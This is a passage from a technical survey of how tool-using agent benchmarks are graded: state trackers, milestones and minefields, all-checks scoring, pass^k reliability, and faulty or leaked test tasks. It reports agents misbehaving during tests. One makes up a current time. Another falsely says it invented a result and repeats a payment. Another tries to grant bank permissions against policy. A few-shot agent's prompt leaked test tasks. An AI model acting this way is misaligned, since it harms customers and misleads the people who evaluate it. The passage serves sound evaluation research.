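Here *h*<sub>t</sub> is the history up to step *t*, and *ŝ*<sub>t</sub> is the inferred or "proxy" state. Suppose a customer with a balance of $450 wants to add $100. The agent sends the request, and the model simulating the payment tool replies that the request succeeded. The state tracker then records a balance of $550. If the agent looks up the balance later, the simulated tool reads $550 from this record. A lookup doesn't change the record, and neither does a write that the tool reports as failed.

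The tracker rereads the whole history each time instead of updating its last answer, so a mistake in one state doesn't necessarily carry over to later ones. At the end, a language model compares the final proxy state and the conversation with the scenario's expected outcome. It decides whether the agent reached the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault. Another judge checks for facts that the simulated user or tools made up.

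Chuang and colleagues wrote 208 scenarios about shopping and account management, and used 51 of them for testing. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort completed 85.8%, and Qwen3-30B completed 65.6%. After training on GPT-5's successful runs in the other scenarios, Qwen3-30B completed 77.3%.

### How far to trust an inferred state

Chuang and colleagues report that their judges agree with people more than 90% of the time, based on 50 conversations labelled by two experts. Three-way agreement between the experts and the judges was reported as 94.7% on whether the tools had made something up, 94.7% on whether the user had, and 82.7% on whether the agent had reached the goal. These figures average just over 90%, but a benchmark score depends mainly on the judgement about the goal, where agreement was lowest.

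Even 82.7% may overstate how often all three raters agreed. With 50 conversations, that share would have to be an even whole percentage. The figure fits an average over the three pairs of raters better, which would mean all three agreed on only 74% of the conversations. The two experts may have disagreed with each other in some of the other 26%, so the judge isn't necessarily wrong in all of them. Still, comparing two databases involves no such uncertainty about what they contain.

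The tracker makes mistakes too. In a separate check, three people judged the tracker's version of 50 states recorded right after a tool call, and the majority found it correct in 92% of cases. An error in the middle of a run can distort the grade, and because the simulated tools read the proxy state, they may also give the agent false information. When the team replaced its usual tracker with the weaker GPT-4o, the share of runs in which a tool returned made-up information rose from 1.3% to 3.6%.

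Changing the judge moved the scores further. The table shows the share of goals completed with three combinations of models.

| Agent | Original models throughout | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, tracker, user and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 85.8% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 77.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 65.8% | 70.6% |
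| Qwen3-235B | 71.7% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6% | 53.8% | 64.6% |

The five agents rank in the same order in every column, and Gemini doesn't seem to favour itself. But every score is 5 to 12 points lower when Gemini is the judge. The method therefore looks more useful for ranking agents within one set-up than for estimating how often an agent would succeed, and scores from different set-ups aren't comparable.

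Unwanted changes are probably the greatest risk. A real database records a duplicate payment automatically, but a state tracker has to detect it in the conversation and record it. Language models aren't yet good at this. In a test cited by Abrich, the best judge, GPT-5.5, identified the problem in only 24% of 232 recorded runs with harmful side effects. That test used long computer tasks, which are harder to follow than a short exchange about an account balance. Chuang and colleagues checked whether individual states were correct but didn't add extra changes to see how many the tracker would detect.

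## Grading the steps on the way

In τ-bench, an agent that fails at the last step gets the same score of 0 as one that never starts, and an agent that breaks a rule on the way to the right result gets the same 1 as one that follows the rules. Grading the steps as well as the result can distinguish these runs. For this purpose, ToolSandbox has the test author list in advance the events that must happen during the run, called *milestones*, and the events that must not, called *minefields*.

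### Milestones for an unsent message

Lu and colleagues explain the method with a user who wants to text somebody while the phone's cellular service is off. The task has four milestones:

1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent calls `search_contacts` with the right arguments.
3. The agent calls `send_message` with the right arguments.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

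Milestones 1 and 2 can come in either order, but both must come before 3, and 3 must come before 4. These rules form a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows point from each milestone to those that must follow it and no path leads back to its start.

The grader compares each milestone with the snapshot of the phone's data and tool calls from every turn, and gives each pair a similarity from 0 to 1. A setting such as cellular service has to match exactly. For message text, the grader uses ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. It then takes the geometric mean of the similarities for a database entry's columns, so a single 0 makes the whole similarity 0. For example, a perfectly worded message sent to the wrong number scores 0 for milestone 4.

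Word overlap is a crude measure of meaning. If the user dictates "I will be late" and the agent sends "I will not be late" to the right number, the recipient will expect the user on time. ROUGE-L still gives the text 0.89, and the geometric mean of that and the score of 1 for the correct number is 0.94.

Once it has the similarities, the grader assigns a snapshot to each milestone. Among all assignments that respect the order, it uses the one with the highest average similarity:

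score<sub>+</sub> = max<sub>f</sub> (1/*m*) Σ<sub>i</sub> sim(*v*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>f(i)</sub>)

Here *m* is the number of milestones, *v*<sub>i</sub> is milestone *i*, and *s*<sub>f(i)</sub> is the snapshot that the assignment *f* gives it. The grader calculates score<sub>−</sub> for the minefields in the same way. The final score is

score = score<sub>+</sub> × 𝟙[score<sub>−</sub> = 0],

where the last factor is 1 if no minefield was hit and 0 otherwise.

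Suppose the text-message task also has a minefield for sending a message to anyone but the friend. The table shows how all the parts work in three invented runs.

| Run | Milestones 1 to 4 | Minefield | Score | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the number, gets an error, turns on cellular service, sends the message | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Not hit | 1.00 | Pass |
| Finds the number, turns on cellular service, then stops | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Not hit | 0.50 | Fail |
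| Sends the message to the friend and also to a second contact | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Hit | 0 | Fail |

The failed attempt in the first run doesn't count toward milestone 3, because cellular service was still off, but it doesn't lower the score either. Wasted steps don't affect the milestone score, so Lu and colleagues report the number of turns separately.

Partial credit helps a developer see where a run went wrong. In one of Lu and colleagues' sample runs, GPT-4o spent most of its turns on the phone's settings and hit the turn limit before it finished the task. A pass-or-fail grade would record only the failure. The milestones show that the agent solved the state dependency and got the phone's position, but used too many turns doing so.

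Partial credit is harder to interpret as a measure of usefulness. An agent that stops halfway through every text-message task averages 0.50. An agent that completes half the tasks and never starts the others gets the same average, but only the second one sends any messages. Every milestone also has the same weight, so looking up a contact counts as much as sending the text.

### When a needed tool is missing

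ToolSandbox uses minefields mainly to test whether an agent recognises that it can't do a task. In 224 of the 1,032 scenarios, the test withholds a tool that the agent needs. One such task requires the current time, but the agent has no tool to look it up. It does have `timestamp_diff`, which calculates the difference between two times. Calling it is a minefield, because the agent would have to guess the current time. GPT-4 made up a time, called the tool and scored 0.

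The other 808 scenarios are tasks that the agent can complete. Lu and colleagues report the average for all scenarios and for the missing-tool group. The middle column below shows the average for the other 808, calculated from the details they give.

| Model (2024) | All scenarios | Tasks the agent can complete | Missing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 81.5 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 72.5 | 57.3 |
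| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.6 | 77.6 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.4 | 56.0 | 76.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 54.9 | 59.2 | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8 | 16.8 | 76.8 |

Mistral 7B had the highest missing-tool score of all 13 models, though it wasn't good at recognising impossible tasks. It often wrote program code instead of calling a tool, so it seldom called a forbidden one. Lu and colleagues call such scores a side effect of poor performance, but the scores still count toward the overall average, and more than half of Mistral's points came from the missing-tool scenarios.

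The same scenarios change the ranking of much better models. Claude 3 Opus is nearly four points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo overall but five points behind it on tasks that the agent can complete. Gemini 1.5 Pro also leads Claude 3 Haiku overall but trails it on those tasks. Gemini did well on tasks that needed only one call, so its high missing-tool score may come from real caution, a tendency to give up early, or both.

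A missing-tool score is therefore useful only alongside the score for tasks the agent can complete. Liu and Han's paired requests for BFCL avoid the problem, because an agent that never acts scores only 50% on them.

### CRM-Agent-Bench: every check must pass

A newer benchmark from the software company Salesforce gives no partial credit. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes 555 tasks in nine areas of business, such as payments, travel and customer support. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools that change a company's records. Each task has its own set of checks, drawn from six kinds.

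| Kind of check | Tasks that have it |
|---|---|
| The agent made the required calls | 529 |
| The calls had the right arguments | 493 |
| The agent told the customer the right things | 402 |
| The final records are correct | 180 |
| The agent did nothing forbidden | 165 |
| The calls came in the right order | 164 |

If *D* is the set of checks for a task and each check *c* gives 0 or 1, the result is their product:

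*Y* = Π<sub>c∈D</sub> *c*

An agent that fails one check fails the whole task. The order check allows unrelated calls between the calls it checks. The ban covers forbidden calls, forbidden arguments and changes to protected records, and an agent breaks it even by trying a forbidden call that the tool refuses.

In one payment task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to charge a customer $15.50, send a receipt, award loyalty points and log the transaction, in that order. It did so correctly and told the customer about the 155 points. The simulated customer then asked for timestamps and other details that the tools hadn't returned. The agent wrongly said it had made up the earlier result, and later ran all four steps again. The checks on calls, order and reply still passed, but the check on the final records failed because the customer now had 310 points instead of 155. Grading only the process would have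 missed the double charge.

CRM-Agent-Bench checks the records in only 200 of its 555 tasks, counting both required and protected records. In the other 355, it judges the agent's calls and messages, so an agent that repeated a payment would fail only if one of those checks caught it.

Sixteen systems passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest. In a comparison of four systems, checking only the reply would have raised the scores by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points. Part of this increase arises because Banerjee and colleagues' reply-only score counts the 153 tasks without a check on the reply as passed.

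In a recent parallel to Mistral's high score, Nemotron Super 3 120B respected every ban in 95.2% of the tasks that have one, the best rate of all sixteen systems. It also made the fewest tool calls, about two per task, and came 14th overall. Across all systems, agents respected the bans in 2,408 of 2,640 runs on these tasks. They passed 1,764 of those runs and failed the other 644 because they didn't do the job properly.

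### Claw-Eval: evidence from outside the agent

To check a process, a grader needs a reliable record of it. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects three kinds of evidence. The test program records every message and tool call. The simulated services, such as email and calendars, keep their own logs of the requests they receive. After the run, the program takes a snapshot of the agent's files. The agent can't see or edit the logs, and the grading scripts enter its workspace only after it has finished.

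Claw-Eval has 300 tasks, 161 of which are mostly office work with such services. The others involve images and video, or professional advice given in a conversation. Each run gets a score from 0 to 1:

score = *s*<sub>safety</sub> × (0.8 *s*<sub>completion</sub> + 0.2 *s*<sub>robustness</sub>)

Completion is a weighted sum of smaller checks, about seven per task. Fixed rules decide some of the checks, and a language model judges the rest. Robustness measures recovery from artificial tool errors. If three kinds of tool return these errors and the agent later gets two of the three to work, it scores 2/3. An agent that encounters none scores 1.

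The benchmark has 125 safety rules across 86 of its tasks, and one forbidden action sets the task's whole score to 0. In one task, the agent has to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list has three people named Zhang. Emailing any of them without asking which one is meant breaks the rule. Nine of the 14 models scored 0 on this task in all three attempts. Ye and colleagues deliberately treat minor and serious violations alike, because they don't consider an agent even partly fit for use if it takes a forbidden, irreversible action.

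Claw-Eval is much more lenient about completion. A run passes with a score of 0.75 or more. The main tests had no artificial errors, so every agent got the full 0.2 for robustness and needed only about 69% of the completion points to pass. An agent can therefore pass Claw-Eval by doing most of the job without breaking a listed rule, whereas to pass CRM-Agent-Bench it must meet every requirement on the list.

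Ye and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the fixed safety rules. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the full conversation, every tool call and the grader's code. In runs by five models, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the rules had found. Two human reviewers, who didn't know which method had flagged which case, agreed with the rules on all 12 disputed cases. In runs by all 14 models, Gemini missed 37 of 96 violations.

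This judge could see the agent's steps, although the paper's summary presents the result as a failure of judges that can't. When Ye and colleagues added the complete service logs, the judge still missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms in 50 clean runs. The advantage over the judge came from applying a fixed rule mechanically. A stronger judge than Gemini 3 Flash might do better. The comparison also can't show how many violations the rules missed, because its 27 cases are the ones the rules found.

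### How many successful runs have a faulty process

The share of successful runs that contain violations depends mostly on what counts as a violation. Cao and colleagues found them in 27% to 78% of successful runs on τ-bench, and these rates are high partly because the researchers counted any misstatement of a price or rule. But in GPT-5's successful airline runs, the most common type of violation, at 35%, was an action that broke the airline's policy.

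Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, looked for different faults and found a much lower rate. They ran six models on BFCL tasks with the agent program OpenClaw and checked the runs for faults such as changing data before resolving an ambiguity, ignoring an error, or committing to an answer on weak evidence. Of the 31,135 runs that passed the task check, 2,904 (9.3%) had such a fault.

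That figure is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. Two people checked 300 of the labels and agreed with 93.3% of them. But if only about one run in ten is faulty, labeling every run as fine would produce almost the same agreement. More than 99% of all the runs passed the task check, far above normal BFCL scores, so the tasks may have been easy or the check lenient. The rate could well differ on harder tasks.

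In CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 524 tasks when graded only on its replies and 464 when graded on the full set of checks. About 11% of the apparent successes were therefore failures, but the reasons include wrong final records as well as faults in the process.

None of these figures is a general rate of hidden failure. To learn how often an agent breaks a particular shop's rules, a developer would have to write down those rules and test the agent against them.

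### The cost of checking the process

Like an answer key, a list of required steps can penalise a valid route that its author didn't foresee. In the text-message example, an agent that found the friend's number in an old message would miss milestone 2, so its score would fall from 1.00 to 0.75 even if the right text arrived. If CRM-Agent-Bench had the same task and required the same call, the agent would fail outright.

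Some agents probably fail CRM-Agent-Bench for this reason. Calls that don't match the required ones are the most common cause of failure for all sixteen systems, accounting for between 54 and 157 failed tasks per system. Many of these agents must have skipped something necessary, but some may have found another valid route. Before adding a task, Banerjee and colleagues run a reference solution to check that it reaches the right state, but this doesn't test whether the benchmark accepts other valid routes. RUT-Bench has a similar risk, because it also requires the essential calls in a permitted order.

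Writing the checks is slow too. For ToolSandbox, one expert wrote the scenarios and milestones, and another played the agent to test them. The team then ran several models on the tasks at least four times to look for mistakes in the grading. They saved some work by extending simple tasks step by step and by using the same milestones for differently worded requests. Lu and colleagues still say the method is hard to scale up because it requires detailed knowledge of the tools and many rounds of correction. They suggest generating milestones automatically.

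*Willful Disobedience* presents *AgentPex*, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and predict a plan for each task. For τ²-bench's airline domain, it found 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order of its actions. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly cancelled two of a customer's seven reservations, but AgentPex flagged it for not looking up the reservations again afterwards and for commenting that the new itinerary "makes more sense". A second lookup might catch a cancellation that had silently failed. The comment breaks a written rule against subjective remarks, but few customers would mind it. Extracting rules automatically takes little effort, but somebody still has to decide which ones matter.

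Other designers don't prescribe a route. *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, records a person doing each task and gives a language-model judge both the recording and the agent's run. The agent may take a different route if it reaches an equivalent result. Designers don't have to list valid routes, but the verdict depends on a model's judgement, and in Claw-Eval's comparison a model judge missed many rule violations.

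Bans are usually easier to justify than required steps because they leave the agent free to choose any other route, but whoever writes the test has to foresee the mistakes. A required step makes sense when the step itself matters. For example, an agent should confirm who is asking before it changes a customer's bank details, even if the request turns out to be genuine. But if an agent looks up a friend's phone number, the user only needs the number to be right, wherever the agent found it.

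## Repeated trials and faulty tasks

Even with careful grading, an agent's results can vary between runs of the same task, because the models behind the agent and the simulated user choose their words partly at random. An average success rate of 75% could describe an agent that always completes three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, or one that fails every task a quarter of the time. A shop could work around the first agent's failures by giving the difficult tasks to people, but the second agent could fail on any customer's request.

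### Counting repeated successes

*pass^k* is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench. The older *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds, comes from code generation, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works. Customer service rarely allows this, because a mistake such as cancelling the wrong order takes effect immediately.

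To estimate either measure, a tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the estimates are

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. The second is the share in which every run failed. Suppose an agent cancels Petra Lind's kettle order correctly in 6 of 8 runs.

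| *k* | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 15/28 = 0.54 | 1 − 1/28 = 0.96 |
| 4 | 15/70 = 0.21 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

The agent failed two of the eight runs. Of the 70 ways to pick four runs, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. None contains only failures, so pass@4 is 1. The two measures are equal at *k* = 1, and the difference between them grows with *k*.

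Estimating pass^4 as 0.75<sup>4</sup> gives 0.32 instead of 0.21. This method gives too high an estimate on average because the observed success rate varies by chance, and taking the fourth power increases the estimate more when the rate is too high than it decreases it when the rate is too low by the same amount.

In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single trial (pass^1) and about 25% in all of eight trials (pass^8). Yao and colleagues took this as a sign of how fragile such agents were. But if GPT-4o had a 61% chance of solving each task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%. It must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely, so its results on a given task were more predictable than the average suggests.

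### ThinkingBox: twenty attempts at every task

Microsoft's ThinkingBox, the test environment behind *One Success Isn't Reliability*, applies the idea to newer models and uses more attempts. Its 507 tasks are set in five invented organizations: a shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, an online bank and a consultancy. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model.

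Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* (2026) describes a task in which a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The guest's first message leaves out the booking reference and the specific request, a room away from elevators and ice machines. GPT-5.4-mini plays the guest and supplies these details if the agent asks. To pass, the agent must add the request to the booking, close the support ticket with the right resolution, and tell the guest that the hotel can't guarantee the room. A program compares the final records with the expected ones, and a language model checks whether the agent told the guest that the room isn't guaranteed.

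Every attempt gets its own copy of the tools and records, which keeps the attempts independent, as pass^k requires.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 401 (79.1%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25.2%) | 462 (91.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (45.6%) | 360 (71.0%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13.4%) | 476 (93.9%) |
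| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 (7.5%) | 453 (89.3%) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra passed more than three times as many tasks in all 20 runs. Astra either always succeeded or always failed on three quarters of the tasks, compared with only a fifth for Kimi-K3. A developer who can check the result and safely start again might prefer Kimi-K3, which solved nearly every task at least once. Astra is the better choice when each attempt changes a real booking, especially if the developer can find out in advance which tasks it fails.

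With 20 runs and *k* = 20, the proper estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks with 20 successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses the shortcut instead, because the proper estimate counts any task with a failure as zero and so barely distinguishes the weaker models. With the shortcut, a task that succeeds 19 times out of 20 still contributes 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 0.36. The paper therefore gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 30.6%, while Microsoft's own account gives 25.25% for the same model.

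Many failed runs would have looked fine to a customer. In 81% of 79,853 failures by 12 models, the agent made at least one tool call meant to change something and the run ended normally. The final records had a wrong value in 78% of the failures and an unwanted extra change in 43%.

In one such run, a bank employee with read-only access to an admin panel asked for permission to edit. Under the bank's policy, the agent should have opened a new access request. Instead, the agent tried to grant the permission directly, got an error because the employee already had access to the panel, and never recovered. The paper attributes about 80% of failures to tool errors or failed lookups that the agent didn't recover from. That share is probably inflated, because a run with such an error counts toward it even if the agent also made a different mistake.

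### How user errors limit the score

Reliability measures also count mistakes that aren't the agent's. In the reviews of τ²-bench conversations by Barres and colleagues, the simulated user made an error that prevented success in 12% of retail conversations and 6% of telecom ones. Suppose these errors strike at random, with the same probability in every task. Even a perfect agent then succeeds in only 88% of retail runs, and its pass^8 is at most

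0.88<sup>8</sup> = 0.36.

At 6%, the limit is 0.94<sup>8</sup> = 0.61. For 20 attempts the limits fall to 0.08 and 0.29.

The limit is higher if the errors cluster in a few tasks. The table shows a perfect agent's scores under four patterns of user error, each of which spoils 12% of all conversations.

| Where the user's errors occur | pass^1 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| In every task, 12% of the time | 0.88 | 0.36 |
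| In half of the tasks, 24% of the time | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| In a fifth of the tasks, 60% of the time | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| In 12% of the tasks, every time | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A single-run average can't distinguish these patterns. Errors probably cluster somewhat in certain tasks, because a simulated user with several fallback choices has more chances to forget one than a user who only wants a refund. If 12% is the right error rate, the true limit for retail is therefore probably above 0.36. That rate comes from six errors in 50 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%.

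The 12% and 6% figures also come from tests with GPT-4.1 as the user. On telecom, a 6% error rate would limit even a perfect agent to 94%, but the best models now score 99% with a different model as the user. The ThinkingBox results also suggest fewer errors. Claude Opus 5 passed 47.5% of the tasks 20 times in a row, so user errors could have spoiled at most about 4% of its runs if they were spread evenly over the tasks.

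The limit may differ between agents, even with the same simulated user. In ThinkingBox, two language models checked 19,390 of the simulated user's messages for unsupported or contradictory claims. They flagged 1.7% of the messages written to Claude Opus 5, 10.4% of those written to GPT-5.4 and 23.9% of those written to GPT-5.2. Human reviewers checked a sample of the flags and confirmed only about half, and a flagged message doesn't necessarily spoil a run. Still, the differences are large enough that an agent's low pass^20 may partly reflect how the simulated user responded to it.

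Technical faults have a similar effect, because ThinkingBox counts a run that ends in a server error as a failure. The team found technical errors in 63 of the 9,157 conversations it checked, or about 0.7%. Errors at this rate hardly change an average score, but if they were spread evenly, a perfect agent would pass at most about 87% of tasks 20 times in a row.

### A passing grade for doing nothing

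The task itself can also be faulty, which shifts the score by the same amount at every *k*. A wrong answer key lowers the score because a correct agent fails every time, while a task that is too easy to pass raises it.

Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the second problem with an agent that does nothing. It passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In the tasks it passes, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, so the database should stay unchanged.

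An agent that returns only empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the roughly 35% scored by GPT-4o, one of the best models in 2024. The empty agent's pass^8 is also 38% because its results are the same on every attempt, while a working agent's pass^k falls with each added attempt. Another agent, which pastes the whole database into the chat, passes 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks.

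Zhu and colleagues describe the 38% as an overestimate of performance, which is true of the empty agent but not necessarily of others. An agent that looks up the ticket, reads the rule and explains the refusal deserves to pass, but the score doesn't distinguish it from one that gave up. It would help to publish the empty agent's score next to the others, and to report separate scores for tasks that require a change and tasks that require a refusal.

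The experiment was part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues drew up after studying 17 widely used agent benchmarks. The first part of the checklist covers whether only an agent with the ability being tested can solve a task, and the second covers whether a pass means that the agent completed it. The third covers reporting, including confidence intervals and the scores of trivial agents. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their grading, and none met every reporting criterion.

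### Wrong answers in τ-bench

Researchers at Amazon later checked every airline and retail task by hand. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that inconsistencies in the original tasks capped the scores an agent could reach at about 70% on airline and 92% on retail.

In one retail task, the answer key includes an exchange of an item for an identical one, although the shop's policy requires a different version. In an airline task, the key includes a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer has changed or cancelled the reservation, which this customer didn't want to do. An agent that follows the policy fails both tasks.

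In other tasks, the user's instruction is incomplete. Cuadron and colleagues found this in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two cards on file, only one of which the grader accepts. Unlike a wrong key, this fault lowers scores more as *k* grows. If the simulated customer picks either card with equal probability, a perfect agent passes one trial 50% of the time but eight in a row only 0.4% of the time.

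Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys, filled in the missing details and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. The table shows scores averaged over three runs, without the safeguards that are *SABER*'s main subject.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
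| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first on the airline tasks, so the original faults had hidden a large difference between the models as well as lowering all the scores. A plausible reason is that models that follow the written policy closely lose more points when the answer key contradicts it.

Only part of the gain comes from fixing wrong answer keys, though. Fuller instructions leave the agent less to find out, so some corrected tasks may be easier than the originals were meant to be. Some of the listed corrections also shouldn't affect the score. For example, the auditors deleted unnecessary flight searches from one key, but τ-bench compares only databases and messages, which a search doesn't change.

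### Deleting tasks or repairing them

HAL, an agent leaderboard from Princeton University, handles the same faults by removing tasks. Its page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26, on which the top agent scores 83.1%. Removing a task is quicker than repairing it and avoids disputes over how to fix it. But each of the remaining 26 tasks accounts for nearly four percentage points of the score, and the smaller set may lack some of the original's harder situations.

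HAL's clean page also lists a score for how consistent each agent's outcomes are. An agent that solves 32.1% of the tasks gets 0.69, while one that solves 78.5% gets 0.50. Consistency is useful only alongside the success rate, since an agent can be consistent by failing the same tasks every time.

τ²-bench needed repairs too, because it had inherited the airline and retail tasks along with their mistakes. Amazon also released a corrected version of this benchmark, τ²-Bench Verified. In March 2026, τ³-bench brought many of those corrections into the official benchmark. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026) credits the Amazon audit and contributions from others, including Anthropic. The changes correct wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten some of the grading.

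EvalScope's *tau3 bench* lists more than 75 fixes in the new version, under airline, retail and banking, while Sierra's announcement mentions airline, retail and telecom. Sierra gives no scores from before and after the fixes. Correcting the answer key should raise a good agent's score, but stricter grading can lower it, so the gains in *SABER* can't be used to convert old scores to new ones.

Similar faults occur outside customer-service tests. Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line work, corrected 28 of its 89 tasks in May. Most of the agents it reran afterwards scored higher, and the largest gain was 12.1%.

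### Test examples in the prompt

Sometimes the tasks are sound but the agent has already seen the answers. HAL's leaderboard once listed a "few-shot" agent for τ-bench, whose prompt included worked examples. The file of examples turned out to contain tasks from the test set. HAL removed all of this agent's results on 8 December 2025, according to its *TAU-bench Airline* page, so the page doesn't show how much the leak helped.

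This leak was in the program around the model, so changing the model wouldn't have removed it. It would also have been hard to spot from the scores, because an agent that has seen the answers tends to succeed repeatedly on the same tasks, just as a reliable one does. A high pass^k therefore doesn't rule out a leak, and someone has to compare the examples with the test tasks to find one.

### How designers look for faults

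τ-bench's designers relied on repetition, with more than 40 runs of every retail task. An agent that can solve a task one time in ten has only a 1.5% chance of failing 40 times in a row, so a complete failure means that the task is either very hard or broken. Somebody then has to read the runs to find out which.

The method found many faults but missed others, as the Amazon audit later showed. It can't detect a task that is too easy to pass, because that task looks like a success. It also works poorly if the agent used for checking makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend looking for agents that keep failing easy tasks, which may mean the key is wrong, and for agents that pass only hard tasks, which may mean they found a shortcut. They also recommend an automatic solution for every task, like AppWorld's.

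For each task, ThinkingBox's reviewers made sure that the user's facts, the policy and the records agreed, that the environment returned to the same starting state for each attempt, and that the grader rejected a run in which the agent did nothing. They also read complete runs, but changed a task only if a run exposed a defect in the task or the grader. A model's failure alone didn't count as evidence against the task. They left out requests with several defensible outcomes, which are common in real customer service, so that the answer key would be clear.

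Comparing repeated runs by different models can also help find faulty tasks. Claude Opus 5 failed 106 of the ThinkingBox tasks in all 20 attempts, while Kimi-K3 never solved 31, so Kimi-K3 passed at least 75 of those 106 at least once. These tasks aren't impossible, but a strong model that gives the same rejected result 20 times may be reading the policy differently from the person who wrote the answer key. A reviewer could start with those tasks.

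### What to record with a score

GPT-5 has at least five published scores on τ-bench's airline tasks.

| Where the score comes from | Tasks | Runs per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TAU-bench Airline*, lower entry | Original | 1 | 30% |
| Cuadron and colleagues | Original | 3 | 45.3% |
| *TAU-bench Airline*, higher entry | Original | 1 | 48% |
| Cao and colleagues | Original | 4 | 60% |
| Cuadron and colleagues | Corrected | 3 | 78.9% |

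The largest difference between two scores from the same team comes from using different versions of the tasks, but that doesn't explain why scores on the original tasks range from 30% to 60%. HAL's two entries both use medium reasoning effort, so the gap between them probably comes mostly from the agent program. Cuadron and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 play the customer and stopped each run after 30 turns, but another team might choose a different model for the customer or a longer limit.

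Two scores are therefore comparable only if both reports state the benchmark version, any tasks left out, the model and prompt behind the simulated user, the agent program, the model's reasoning setting and the turn limit. For pass^k, they also need to state the number of runs, the formula, and whether technical errors count as failures. The publication date can matter too. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.9% in Microsoft's August account of ThinkingBox and 32.1% in the revised paper.

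Benchmark reports have to list the number of runs separately from the number of tasks. A score near 50% from one run of 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 14 points, so most of the differences near the top of HAL's airline leaderboard could be chance. Repeating the same tasks reduces this margin only up to a point. GPT-5.4's average on ThinkingBox comes from 20 runs of each of 507 tasks. Treating all 10,140 runs as independent would give a margin of less than one point, but it would ignore that a different set of tasks might have been easier or harder. ThinkingBox therefore resamples whole tasks, each with all 20 of its results, which gives a margin of about three points.

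## The benchmarks side by side

Benchmarks with different designs can measure different things, even when their versions, models and settings are fully reported. The table compares twelve benchmarks on their main design choices.

| Benchmark | State | State dependency | User | Live run | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL 1–2 | None | None | None after the request | No, one reply | The call or its output |
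| BFCL 3–4 (multi-turn tasks) | Yes | In some tasks | Scripted | Tools are live, user messages are fixed | State and required lookups after each turn |
| API-Bank | Yes | Not tested | Scripted | Mostly not; the hardest 50 dialogues come close | Each call's effect and result |
| ToolTalk | Yes | Not tested | Scripted | Within each turn only | Expected calls and wrong changes |
| ToolBench | None that the test tracks | None | None after the request | Yes | The answer, with a language model as judge |
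| ToolSandbox | Yes | Yes, sometimes nested | Simulated | Yes | Required and forbidden events, including changes of state |
| τ-bench | Yes | Partly: one change can block another | Simulated | Yes | Final database and facts told to the user |
| τ²-bench telecom | Yes | Yes, across the agent's and the user's tools | Simulated, with tools | Yes | Final state of the phone |
| τ³-Banking | Yes | Partly: one change can block another | Simulated, with tools in some tasks | Yes | Final database |
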